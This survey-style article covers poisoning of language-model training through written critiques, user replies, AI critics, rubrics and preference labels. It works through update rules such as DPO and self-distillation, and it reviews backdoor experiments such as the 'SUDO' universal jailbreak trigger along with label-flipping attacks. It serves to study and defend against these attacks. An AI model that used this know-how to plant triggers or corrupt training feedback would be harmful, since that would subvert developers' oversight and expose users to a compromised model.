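# Poisoning and Sabotage of AI Training Through Written Critiques

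## Written critiques as a training signal, and who could corrupt them

In language model training, a written critique is free text about what is right or wrong with a model's answer, which developers use to change the model. Paid annotators write critiques, ordinary users write them unintentionally when they correct a chatbot, and AI systems now write them in bulk. All of these contributors have some influence over the trained model, and some may write bad critiques, through haste or on purpose. Poisoning means putting corrupted items into training data in order to change the trained model. Most of what researchers know about it concerns other kinds of data, and few studies have directly poisoned human-written critiques.

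### Preference labels and critiques

The standard way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator (anyone whose judgement enters training) marks the better one. That mark, with no reason attached, is a preference label. Developers collect tens of thousands of labels and train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers annotators preferred. The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language as feedback, traces the method to work by Christiano and colleagues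 in 2017 and its first large-scale use to InstructGPT in 2022. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, drops the reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Some researchers replace human annotators with AI judges, which are language models that compare or score answers.

An answer from HelpSteer3, a public dataset that the chip company NVIDIA released in 2025, shows what a critique adds. The prompt was just "Tourism marriage". The model took this to mean a destination wedding, made eight numbered points about such weddings and listed ten places to hold one. Under preference labelling, an annotator would compare that answer with a second one and pick a number between −3 (the first is much better) and +3 (the second is much better). The reward model would learn only from that number, which could lower the score of the whole answer but could not identify a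 weak point in it. Three annotators wrote critiques instead, and *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) prints all three. One annotator found the answer perfectly helpful. The other two found it mostly helpful; one explained what it did well, and the other objected that the fourth point, "unique experiences", was too generic to deserve its own bullet. A human editor who worked from the critiques deleted that point and kept the other seven.

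Tayal and colleagues rank training methods by how much of the written critique they keep. The methods that keep the most train the model on the full critique together with the corrected answer. In others, developers use critiques only to decide which answers to keep, or reduce them to a score for each step of reasoning. Preference labels keep the least. Because the full critique carries the most information, Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained on it may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones.

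### HelpSteer3, a dataset of human critiques

HelpSteer3's prompts come from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots, and a range of commercially licensed models wrote the answers. The dataset has 40,821 samples, according to *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same NVIDIA team. Each sample has one prompt (sometimes a whole conversation), two answers and up to three critiques per answer. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries wrote the critiques, all in English. The contractor Scale AI recruited annotators for general, scientific and coding tasks, and the contractor Translated did so for multilingual tasks. Three to five people judged each task, and NVIDIA kept the three judgements that agreed most closely.

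Each critique had to be 2 to 10 sentences long and open with a fixed phrase, such as "The response is mostly helpful", that gave one of five grades from "not" to "perfectly". Every critique therefore contains a rating as well as reasons. The average length is 438 characters, and 519 for code, where annotators had more concrete faults to point out. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on preference labels for the same prompts and answers, reproduces the instructions to annotators. These ruled out vague statements, lists and the first person. They also required annotators to leave out links to any page they had used for fact-checking, so a reader cannot tell what, if anything, the annotator looked up.

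The same instructions put both kinds of feedback on one form. Annotators rated each answer, justified the rating in a critique, ranked the two answers and explained the ranking in a sentence or two. A dishonest annotator could corrupt the critique and the label together and make them agree.

With three to five critiques for each of 81,642 answers, the dataset has roughly 245,000 to 408,000 critiques. If 7,000 annotators shared the work evenly, each would have written a few dozen, or about one part in 7,000 of the data. Real workloads are rarely even, so the busiest annotators probably wrote far more.

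NVIDIA trained one model to imitate the critiques and another to edit answers in line with them, using 14,461 answers that human editors had worked on. The two models then improved answers to some 22,000 prompts. Training on these improved answers raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues instead used a language model to extract yes-or-no principles from the critiques, such as "code readability: no". They trained a reward model on these principles and used it to train a policy. In both cases, an annotator's critique passes through other models before it affects the final one. A single false critique might well be diluted in the process, but the model that imitates critiques could learn a consistent slant and repeat it in far more critiques than any annotator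 writes.

### Users, AI critics and rubrics

Users' replies are a cheaper source of critiques. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) trains models on the messages people typed after reading an answer. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet, demands YES or NO, gets a full sentence and complains, "I said YES or NO only". The method shows the model the complaint and recomputes the probability of each word in the original answer. Training then makes the surplus words less likely even when there is no complaint. This is self-distillation, which trains a model to answer without the feedback as it would have answered after reading it. Training on about 50,000 replies from 14,000 WildChat conversations raised the open model Qwen3-8B from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, without labels or ratings.

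Users do not always want what a developer wants. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which the user responds with approval after the model complies with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safety training. The user was probably not trying to corrupt anyone's training data, and the approval may have been sincere, but a method that learns from replies could still treat it as positive feedback.

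Where people are too slow or too expensive, language models called AI critics write the critiques instead. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the policy answers, receives a critique and revises, and is then trained to make its first attempt as good as its revised answer. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) used a critic with fixed weights that went through the policy's reasoning step by step. Training on its critiques beat training on a right-or-wrong reward alone by 16.11 percentage points and self-distillation from the reference solution by 5.27 points.

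Written feedback can also reduce the number of expert assessments that training needs. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had a strong model stand in for a human expert and write long assessments of a weaker model's work, which they used to train a reward model. This matched the results of training directly on the expert's scores while using a third as many expert assessments for short stories and a tenth as many for research plans. Reward models given only the scores did much less well. Ye and Benton did not test dishonest experts, but if training needs fewer assessments, each one has more influence, and that should also be true of bad ones.

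The remaining route is the rubric, a written list of criteria for judging answers. A rubric is not quite a critique, since its author often writes it before any answer exists, but it is written feedback all the same. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of turning one into a reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

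Here $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight, and $s$ the score that a judge, usually an AI judge, gives the answer on that criterion. Some rubrics are written for a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, and marked each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026) used criteria curated by experts, about seven per prompt. Constitutions are short sets of principles that apply to every prompt, and Shan and Shao treat them as less tailored rubrics.

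A critique applies to one answer, whereas a criterion is used to score every answer the policy gives to its prompt throughout training. Suppose someone adds an eleventh item to a legitimate ten-item rubric, and the new item rewards answers that recommend a certain product. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Whenever the answers tie on the ten legitimate items, the eleventh alone determines which answers are reinforced.

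People are paid to write and apply rubrics. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI laboratories, has advertised for a "Rubrics Writer / Auditor". In another listing, *JSON-fluent & Rubrics Expert*, it offered graders $50 to $175 an hour for a weekend sprint that began on the day of the advertisement.

### Careless and malicious annotators

A careless annotator gives wrong feedback through haste, ignorance or shortcuts, with no target in mind. In the early rounds of editing for HelpSteer3, many editors set the critiques aside and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was because deleting text is easier than writing it. If many people take the same shortcut, their errors push the model in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

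A malicious annotator gives wrong feedback on purpose. The crudest aim is to make the model worse overall. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, gives label flipping as the standard case, in which the attacker reverses labels. With critiques, the equivalent is to praise bad answers and find fault with good ones. A more ambitious attacker wants one particular change, such as a false belief or a favourable view of some company. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies ordinary users who exploit feedback to plant false knowledge that then reaches everyone, and counts an attack as successful when the model's output shows the influence of the planted claims. A still narrower aim is a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, sentence or style of writing. Without the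 trigger, the model behaves normally and ordinary tests find nothing.

Attacks also differ in how hard they are to detect. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records what share of the data the attacker had to corrupt in each attack, whether the effect survived further training, and whether the attack was "clean label", meaning that a person who inspected the poisoned items would find their labels correct. Critiques seem well suited to clean-label attacks. An annotator who complains about length only when an answer mentions a certain company may never write a false sentence. Each critique would pass inspection, and only someone who compared many of that annotator's critiques would notice the bias.

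What an attacker can attempt depends on what the job lets them see and control.

| Contributor | Sees | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid critique writer | The conversation and both answers | Own critiques and ratings; whether to skip a task | Prompts, answers, colleagues' critiques |
| Paid editor | The answer and its critiques | The rewritten answer | Prompts, critiques |
| Chat user | Own conversation | The prompts and the replies | The model's answer; whether the conversation enters training |
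| AI critic | The prompt and the answer, sometimes a reference solution | The critique of every answer it receives | Prompts, answers |
| Rubric author | The prompt, sometimes a reference answer | The criteria and often their weights | The answers; how the judge applies the criteria |

Letting annotators skip samples gives them more power over a dataset than it might seem. In the preference version of HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues dropped every sample that even one annotator had marked as having no valid answer, so one person could remove a sample from the dataset.

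Being able to choose the prompt matters most for backdoors, because the trigger has to appear during training. A chat user can type it into the prompt. HelpSteer3's annotators were given their prompts, so an attacker among them would have had to use a trigger that already occurred there, such as Python code or the name of a well-known company, and slant the critique whenever it appeared. An attacker who wrote only a few dozen critiques might never see a rare trigger.

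This raises the questions of how far corrupted text can steer a model by these routes, whether text is a more or less effective means of attack than preference labels, and what checks could catch the corruption. Preference labels carry less information, but they also leave a dishonest annotator less room to explain the dishonesty away. Possible checks include giving each answer to several annotators, searching the feedback for odd patterns and auditing the trained model. Tayal and colleagues call for records of where each piece of feedback came from and for benchmarks of adversarial feedback. The attack figures they cite, including a 96.7% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o, come from hostile text that misled models already in use, not from hostile text in training data.

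## What the training rules imply about the power of a critique and of a label

How far one corrupted training item can steer a model depends first on the update rule, the formula that turns the item into a change in the model's weights. The papers that introduced these rules tested them on ordinary feedback, and none tested planted false human critiques, so most of what follows about attackers is deduced from the formulas.

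### What a flipped label does

Training on preference labels usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score and treats each label as a noisy comparison of two scores. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

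where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the score of the other, with a force equal to the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite label.

A flipped label has more force than an honest one when the reward model already ranks a pair correctly. Suppose the model scores a good answer 2 points above a bad one, which implies that annotators will prefer it 88% of the time. An honest label pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.12, while a flipped label pushes them together with a force of 0.88, more than seven times as hard. But honest labels usually far outnumber flipped ones, and the total forces balance at a gap that depends on the share of labels that are honest. If honest annotators always agree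 and attackers flip one label in ten on such pairs, the gap settles at $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$, and the good answer still scores higher. To reverse the ranking, attackers would have to flip more than half of the labels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same idea to the policy without a separate reward model. For one labelled pair, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the gradient

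$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it from before training. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the policy must stay to that copy. Training moves against the gradient, so it makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely. A flipped label swaps the two answers and so reverses this effect. When training begins, the policy and its copy are identical, so both values of $\hat r$ are zero and the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is one half. One flipped label therefore cancels one unflipped label on the same pair. The factor rises above one half if $\hat r$ becomes higher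 for the answer that the flipped label marks as rejected, but it can never exceed 1.

Nothing in either rule refers to any text except the two answers. Someone who flips a label on two hotel recommendations cannot make the model recommend a third hotel, because the label does not contain its name. Rafailov and colleagues also give the best policy for any reward $r$, which is the starting policy with its probabilities reweighted:

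$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training on labels therefore multiplies the probabilities of answers the model could already give. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one half would require its reward to exceed that of the alternatives by about $13.8\beta$.

Many labels together can steer a policy towards a new behaviour, even though a single label cannot describe one. If an annotator always prefers the answer with more exclamation marks, the reward model may learn to reward exclamation marks in general, and the policy could then write more of them than appeared in any answer the annotator saw.

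The limit also depends on the attacker supplying only the label. In the standard DPO recipe, the starting policy writes both answers, but developers often reuse public preference datasets. Anyone who contributes complete pairs to such a dataset can put anything in the winning answer.

Another assumption is that label attackers cannot choose the prompts. This does not hold for chat users, who could ask the model for the exact sentence they want and then vote for it.

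### Four routes from a critique to the weights

Developers turn critiques into weight changes in four main ways, which differ in what happens to the attacker's words.

| Route | What happens to the critique's words | What training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | A model follows them in a rewrite; developers then discard them | The whole rewritten answer |
| Training conditioned on the critique | They stay in the model's input | The existing answer, when similar feedback appears in the prompt |
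| Self-distillation | The model rereads its answer in their light; developers then discard them | Words the model prefers after reading them |
| Conversion into a score | A judge reduces them to a number | The existing answer, if the number is high |

### Fine-tuning on revised answers

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large-scale trial of any of these methods, on summaries of Reddit posts. Experienced, paid annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary in their own words. A version of GPT-3 then wrote five revisions in response to each critique. The researchers kept the revision that best incorporated the critique and fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce it from the post alone.

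The last step does not use the critique itself, but the revision contains its content. If an annotator falsely complained that a summary had left out the poster's regret at buying a certain brand of car, the revision would probably add the regret. Fine-tuning would then raise the probability of every word in the revision, even if the model would never have written it unprompted, which one false label cannot do.

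The method for choosing among revisions gives a false critique more power. Scheurer and colleagues asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the feedback and ranked the revisions by the probability of "Yes". A revision that ignored a false critique would therefore rank last. In their derivation, each revision should be weighted by its quality, but they could not compute that weight. They scored compliance instead, assuming that all revisions were equally good "due to the high quality of human feedback". That assumption fails when an annotator is malicious.

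The attack still needs a model that can follow the critique. When Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A version with 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.2% of the time, so most false critiques would have failed on it, as most true ones did. Today's models follow instructions much better, which makes both true and false critiques more effective.

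A reward that does not depend on the critique can block part of the attack. In the self-distillation method of *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, training weights each revised answer $y'$ by

$$A = R(x,y') - b$$

where $R$ is the reward of the revised answer and $b$ is the average reward of the model's first attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the first attempts at a maths problem average 0.4, and a false critique leads the model to a wrong revision with a reward of 0. The weight is −0.4, so training makes the sabotaged answer less likely. But the reward only protects what it measures. If a critique improves a short story from 0.4 to 0.8 and also gets a brand name into it, the weight is +0.4 and applies to the brand name too.

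This protection disappears if the critic also controls the reward. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on both first attempts and revisions. In one version, a fixed rule compared each final answer with the known solution, so a misleading critique could produce a wrong revision but could not get it rewarded. In the other version, a model wrote a step-by-step critique that ended in a verdict, and the verdict set the reward, so a corrupted critic could propose a change and reward the model for making it.

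In Zhang and colleagues' method, the policy revises its answers only when every first attempt at a question has failed. When the critic is a model, it also decides whether the attempts failed. They gave extra weight to words in the revisions that had low probability under the policy, and removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Both choices help the policy learn unfamiliar solutions, but would also help it learn unfamiliar errors.

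### Training conditioned on the critique

Developers can also leave the critique in the model's input during training. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a "feedback-conditional policy", which learns to produce an answer given the prompt and the feedback the answer received. To get good answers after training, developers put favourable feedback in the prompt. The method treats a critique as a caption for the answer, an idea that comes from image generators, which learn from captioned pictures and can then combine captions in new ways.

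A false critique is then a wrong caption. If $f$ is the feedback, the trained model approximates

$$\pi(y\mid x,f)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,p(f\mid x,y)$$

where the last factor is how often annotators give feedback $f$ to answer $y$. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a certain flaw, and honest annotators praise 90% of sound answers and 10% of flawed ones. When developers ask for an answer that would earn praise, the flaw appears 1.2% of the time. If dishonest annotators raise the rate of praise for flawed answers to 50%, it appears 5.8% of the time.

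Training uses the attacker's words unchanged here, but the model learns to produce an answer that already existed. Like a false label, a false critique therefore can't introduce a new answer, but it can be more specific than a label. An attacker could describe only the answers that favour one company as "accurate and up to date", and the model would then favour that company whenever developers asked for accurate and up-to-date answers.

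If developers pair the critique with a revised answer instead, the model may learn to obey critiques indiscriminately, as Tayal and colleagues warn. A poisoned example then teaches it both the false content and the habit of accepting such content from a critic.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* trains the policy on the text of the critique itself, a method it calls feedback modelling. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to predict the critique $c$ of an answer $y$ by minimising $-\log\pi(c\mid x,y)$. This raises the probability of every word the critic wrote, so an attacker could teach the model whole sentences of their choice. These sentences would appear mainly when someone asked the model for a critique, and might not affect its ordinary answers. But in the same paper, the trained model also criticises and revises its own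 answers for up to five rounds, so a planted complaint could reappear in those critiques and change the answers.

### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, the effect of a critique depends on how the model itself reads it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced the algorithm, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), mainly for feedback such as error messages from code. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied it to users' replies. The policy answers a prompt $x$ with a series of tokens (words or parts of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and the user replies with a message $o$. As in the "YES or NO" example, the method then recomputes the probability of each token with the reply in the prompt. The advantage of token $i$ is

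$$A_i=\log \pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

Suppose a user asks for a hotel in a small town and the model names the Harbour, which it had given a probability of 0.20. The user falsely replies that the Harbour closed last year. With this complaint in the prompt, the probability falls to 0.02, so the advantage is $\ln(0.02/0.20)=-2.30$. Training will make the model less likely to recommend the Harbour to the next person who asks, even though the complaint won't be in that person's prompt. If the model had good evidence that the hotel was open, the complaint might lower the probability only to 0.19, and the advantage would be −0.05, about a forty-fifth as large.

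How the model interprets a critique therefore limits what the critique can change. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the advantages for 24 exchanges. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, informal words such as "Hey" and "Just" got large negative advantages. When a user followed an email request with the unrelated question "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout, so an attacker gains little from irrelevant text.

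A relevant and plausible lie is another matter. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO does not by itself separate benign signals from adversarial ones, and their own theory explains why. They suppose that users choose replies according to a hidden reward, and that the model treats a reply as evidence about its answer, in the manner of Bayes' rule. On average, the advantage of a whole answer is then

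$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the reward of the user who is replying and $Z$ is a normalising term. Under these assumptions, training serves whoever writes the replies. If that person is malicious, it serves them.

The wording of the prompt also affects how readily the model accepts a reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues tell the model that the reply is a future user message and instruct it to "use this to guide your answer". Hübotter and colleagues instead follow the feedback with an instruction to solve the original question correctly, which leaves the model more room to reject bad advice. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt for interpreting feedback. For instance, a developer could tell the model to distrust unsupported factual claims.

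### Which words a reply can promote

Lowering the probability of the Harbour is only half of what an attacker might want. They might also want the model to recommend a rival, and whether SDPO allows this depends on how developers compute the update. The full training loss compares two distributions over every possible next token $v$: the probabilities $p_v$ before the model reads the reply and $q_v$ after. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p_v\log(p_v/q_v)$, at each position in the answer. The probabilities $q_v$ stay fixed during the update, so the gradient at one position is

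$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}=-\sum_v p_v\,\log\frac{q_v}{p_v}\;\nabla_\theta\log p_v$$

Every possible token has its own advantage, $\log(q_v/p_v)$, whether or not the model chose it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues used an estimate that takes less computation because it keeps only the token the model sampled. Suppose the user had added "Try the Station instead", and this raised the probability of "Station" from 0.10 to 0.40. The one-sample update lowers the probability of "Harbour", the sampled token, and the freed probability passes to other words. But the update has no term for the reply's effect on "Station", so the user's recommendation is lost. The full sum has a term for "Station", with an advantage of $\ln(0.40/0.10)=+1.39$, so it can promote a hotel the model never named.

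Even the full sum favours words that were already plausible, because it multiplies each advantage by the word's current probability. For "Station" that factor is 0.10. If a hotel name has a probability of one in a million, its advantage is scaled down a millionfold, however strongly the reply recommends it. A single reply can therefore shift probability between plausible words much more easily than it can introduce a new one.

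Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the one-sample update equals the full one on average, but their proof holds the user's reply fixed while the sampled token varies. Real users reply to the answer they got, so the difference between the updates may still matter over many conversations. Someone who complained about the Harbour would have written something else if the model had named the Station. To promote the Station under the one-sample rule, an attacker has to wait until the model names it and then praise it, or mention it in the prompt so that the model is more likely to name it.

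A reply's effect on longer passages is similarly limited. SDPO compares probabilities along the original answer, so the model predicts each word from the original words before it. A reply can change which word the model prefers next, but it cannot teach a whole new paragraph in one update, whereas fine-tuning on a revised answer can.

Developers have further limited what a reply can do, mostly to save memory or keep training stable. Hübotter and colleagues compute the advantage separately for the 100 most likely tokens and lump the rest together. *AdviSD* (2026), which trains a model to advise stronger ones, uses only a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do the same in *OpenClaw-RL*, a system that trains AI agents on their users' replies. Their main experiments used only the top four, so a reply could not directly change the probability of any other token.

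OpenClaw-RL's developers found that a hint in the prompt could change a token's probability by an extreme factor, and they also limited the advantage to between −1 and +1 in their experiments with personal agents. With that cap, the false complaint about the Harbour would count as −1 instead of −2.30. Without a cap, the strength of a critique has no fixed upper limit. For example, a fall in probability from 0.20 to 0.00002 gives an advantage of −9.2, whereas in DPO the factor on each label never exceeds 1.

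Self-distillation can also weaken its own filter over time. Hübotter and colleagues slowly updated the model that reads the feedback along with the policy, because this improved results. If the policy learns a false claim, the reader gradually learns it too and may then accept similar claims more easily. Using the original model as the reader throughout would prevent this, and in their coding experiments it lowered best accuracy by less than two percentage points.

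Where correctness is easy to test, developers can add a check that does not depend on how the model reads the critique. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) applies self-distillation only to incorrect answers and fine-tunes the model directly on correct ones. Under this rule, a false complaint about a correct answer could hardly train the model away from it. No such test exists for most advice, opinions or prose.

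### Conversion into a score

The remaining route discards the most of the critique's content. In OpenClaw-RL, a judge model reads each user reply and votes several times on the agent's previous action: +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for neither. The majority vote becomes the reward. The policy receives the same −1 for the whole answer whether the user wrote one angry word or three paragraphs of false detail. An attacker who can only change this number has roughly as much power as someone who supplies labels.

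The text still matters at one point, when the judge reads it. A reply might describe a failed task as a success or include instructions for the judge. Taking several votes evens out random variation in the judge's decisions, but it does not help much against a misleading reply, because every vote depends on that same reply.

OpenClaw-RL also keeps some of the text through a second channel. The judge model checks whether the reply contains a usable correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint for self-distillation. The attacker's exact wording is lost, but the point of the complaint can survive. When there are several candidate hints, Wang and colleagues choose the one that changes the model's most likely next words the least. This excludes hints that would pull the model far from its usual behaviour, so a small, plausible falsehood would pass more easily than a wild one.

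### Information, belief and legibility

The main argument that text is the stronger attack is that it carries more information than a label. Zhang and colleagues quantify this for honest feedback. Suppose a solution has $L$ steps with $|\mathcal{S}|$ options at each. A learner told only whether the whole solution is right may have to search through about $|\mathcal{S}|^L$ possibilities. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the number falls to about $|\mathcal{S}|L$, and if it also gives the correction, to about $L$. With ten options and five steps, that is 100,000, 50 and 5. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who wants the model to learn a particular five-step behaviour, because they can describe the behaviour in text but with labels have to wait for the model to produce it by chance.

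The argument assumes that the model acts on the critique it reads, which depends on how the critique is written. Zhang and colleagues took the 29% of training questions that a model trained by reinforcement learning had failed in all four attempts, and asked it to revise its answers. The model solved 7% of these questions when told only that its answer was wrong, 7% when also given the correct final answer, and 55% when given step-by-step critiques. These critiques were meant to help, and the questions came from mathematics and science, but the result suggests that a false critique with detailed reasons would do more damage than a false assertion without them.

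An SDPO update measures only what a critique does to one answer to one question, even if the critique is a general instruction such as "Never recommend the Harbour". In a prompt, that instruction applies to every question about hotels for as long as it stays there. In training, whether its effect spreads to other questions depends on how the model's weights generalise, and that is equally true of labels. A critique has a clear advantage over a label here only when developers reuse its text, for example by turning a complaint into a rubric item or by training a model to imitate the critic.

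A flipped label looks like any other label, so a reviewer can find it only by judging both answers again. With a critique, the reviewer can read the text and check its claims. A phone call would be enough to check the complaint about the Harbour, for example. The attacker therefore needs a critique that is persuasive enough to change the model's predictions and ordinary enough to escape notice. Selective but true complaints can meet both conditions.

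Legibility also depends on what developers keep. The training set in Scheurer and colleagues' method contains posts and revised summaries, but not the critiques that prompted the revisions. Unless someone had stored the original critique and linked it to the summary, a reviewer who found the invented regret about the car could not tell whether an annotator had asked for it or the model had made it up.

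## Experiments that poison preference labels

Since 2023, researchers have tested label poisoning in controlled experiments, which give a baseline for judging attacks through text. In most of them, they simulate dishonest annotators by altering an existing dataset with a script, then retrain a model on it. Several experiments use the harmlessness portion of a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. That portion has 42,537 pairs of answers, each with a label for the less harmful one, so 1% of it is about 425 labels.

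### The first attacks

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined an annotator who writes harmful requests, ends each one with the word "SUDO" and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator aims to create a universal backdoor, so that the trained model gives a harmful answer to any request with SUDO added but still refuses harmful requests without it.

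The researchers tested the attack on Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to corrupt the smaller reward model. Before the attack, it gave the safer answer a higher score in 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained SUDO. Afterward, the figure was 42.5% for prompts with SUDO and 74.5% for prompts without it.

Corrupting the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and the backdoor appeared only when they poisoned 5% of the pairs, about 2,100. Without SUDO, the policy's answers stayed as safe as before.

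The gap arises because the attacker loses control in the second stage. The policy has to write something harmful after SUDO before any reward can reinforce it, and it encounters SUDO only as often as the word appears in the training prompts. Poisoning more pairs helps by making the reward model more confident and by putting SUDO into more prompts. The second effect depends on developers using the same prompts in both stages, as Rando and Tramèr assumed. A narrower backdoor, for requests about murder only, worked with 3% of pairs poisoned.

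RankPoison (Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues, 2024) works without a trigger. It selects labels to flip so that the model learns to write longer answers but otherwise behaves normally. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can add complete pairs, including the text of both answers. Poisoned pairs amounting to 1–5% of the dataset were enough to make a model mention a chosen entity favourably or unfavourably. *PoisonBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared many models under such attacks and found that larger ones were not consistently more resistant.

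### Choosing which labels to flip

Attackers who can choose which labels to flip need fewer of them. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, worked out how many fewer for an attacker who cannot change prompts or answers. A reward model that scores answers on a few thousand internal features cannot register 100,000 labels separately, so different sets of flips can produce the same reward model. Let $\zeta_0$ list the label changes in an existing attack, and let each column of the matrix $\Phi$ hold the difference in features between the two answers in one pair. The attacker then looks for the cheapest equivalent attack:

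$$\min_{\zeta}\ \|\zeta\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi\zeta_0$$

Each changed label must also stay within its possible values. More labels per feature give the attacker more ways to satisfy the equation and so avoid more flips.

Kusaka and colleagues started from a RankPoison attack that flipped 5% of the labels, and they trained their models with DPO. On Anthropic's larger dataset of 160,800 pairs, the original attack flipped about 8,000 labels and made the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 108% longer on average. Their method needed 30% fewer flips and still made answers 87% longer. It needed 8–13% fewer flips on a dataset half that size, but no fewer on one with only 3,820 pairs, fewer than the models had features. The method assumes an attacker who can see the whole dataset and flip any label, whereas a paid annotator sees only the pairs that the employer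 assigns.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, found a much larger reduction in the amount of poisoned data needed for backdoors. They repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack with DPO in place of PPO, on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Their attacker first trains a model on the clean data, then picks the pairs that this model ranks most confidently, because flipping those labels has the most effect.

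GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the training data, Llama 2 scored 3.42 when the attacker chose which 0.5% of labels to flip, and 2.26 when the same number were flipped at random. Random flips had to reach 4% of the labels, about 1,700 instead of 212, to produce a similar score (3.43). The strongest attacks produced scores above 4.

Choosing pairs in a similar way had not helped against PPO, and Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is easier to poison. They suspect that PPO's separate reward model makes it more robust. But when the flips were random, poisoning DPO took 4–5% of the data, about as much as PPO, so their conclusion depends on the attacker being able to choose which pairs to flip. The most influential pairs also differed between models, with Mistral and Gemma sharing 22% of theirs and Llama 2 sharing almost none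 with either. An attacker without access to the developer's model would have to choose pairs using a similar one.

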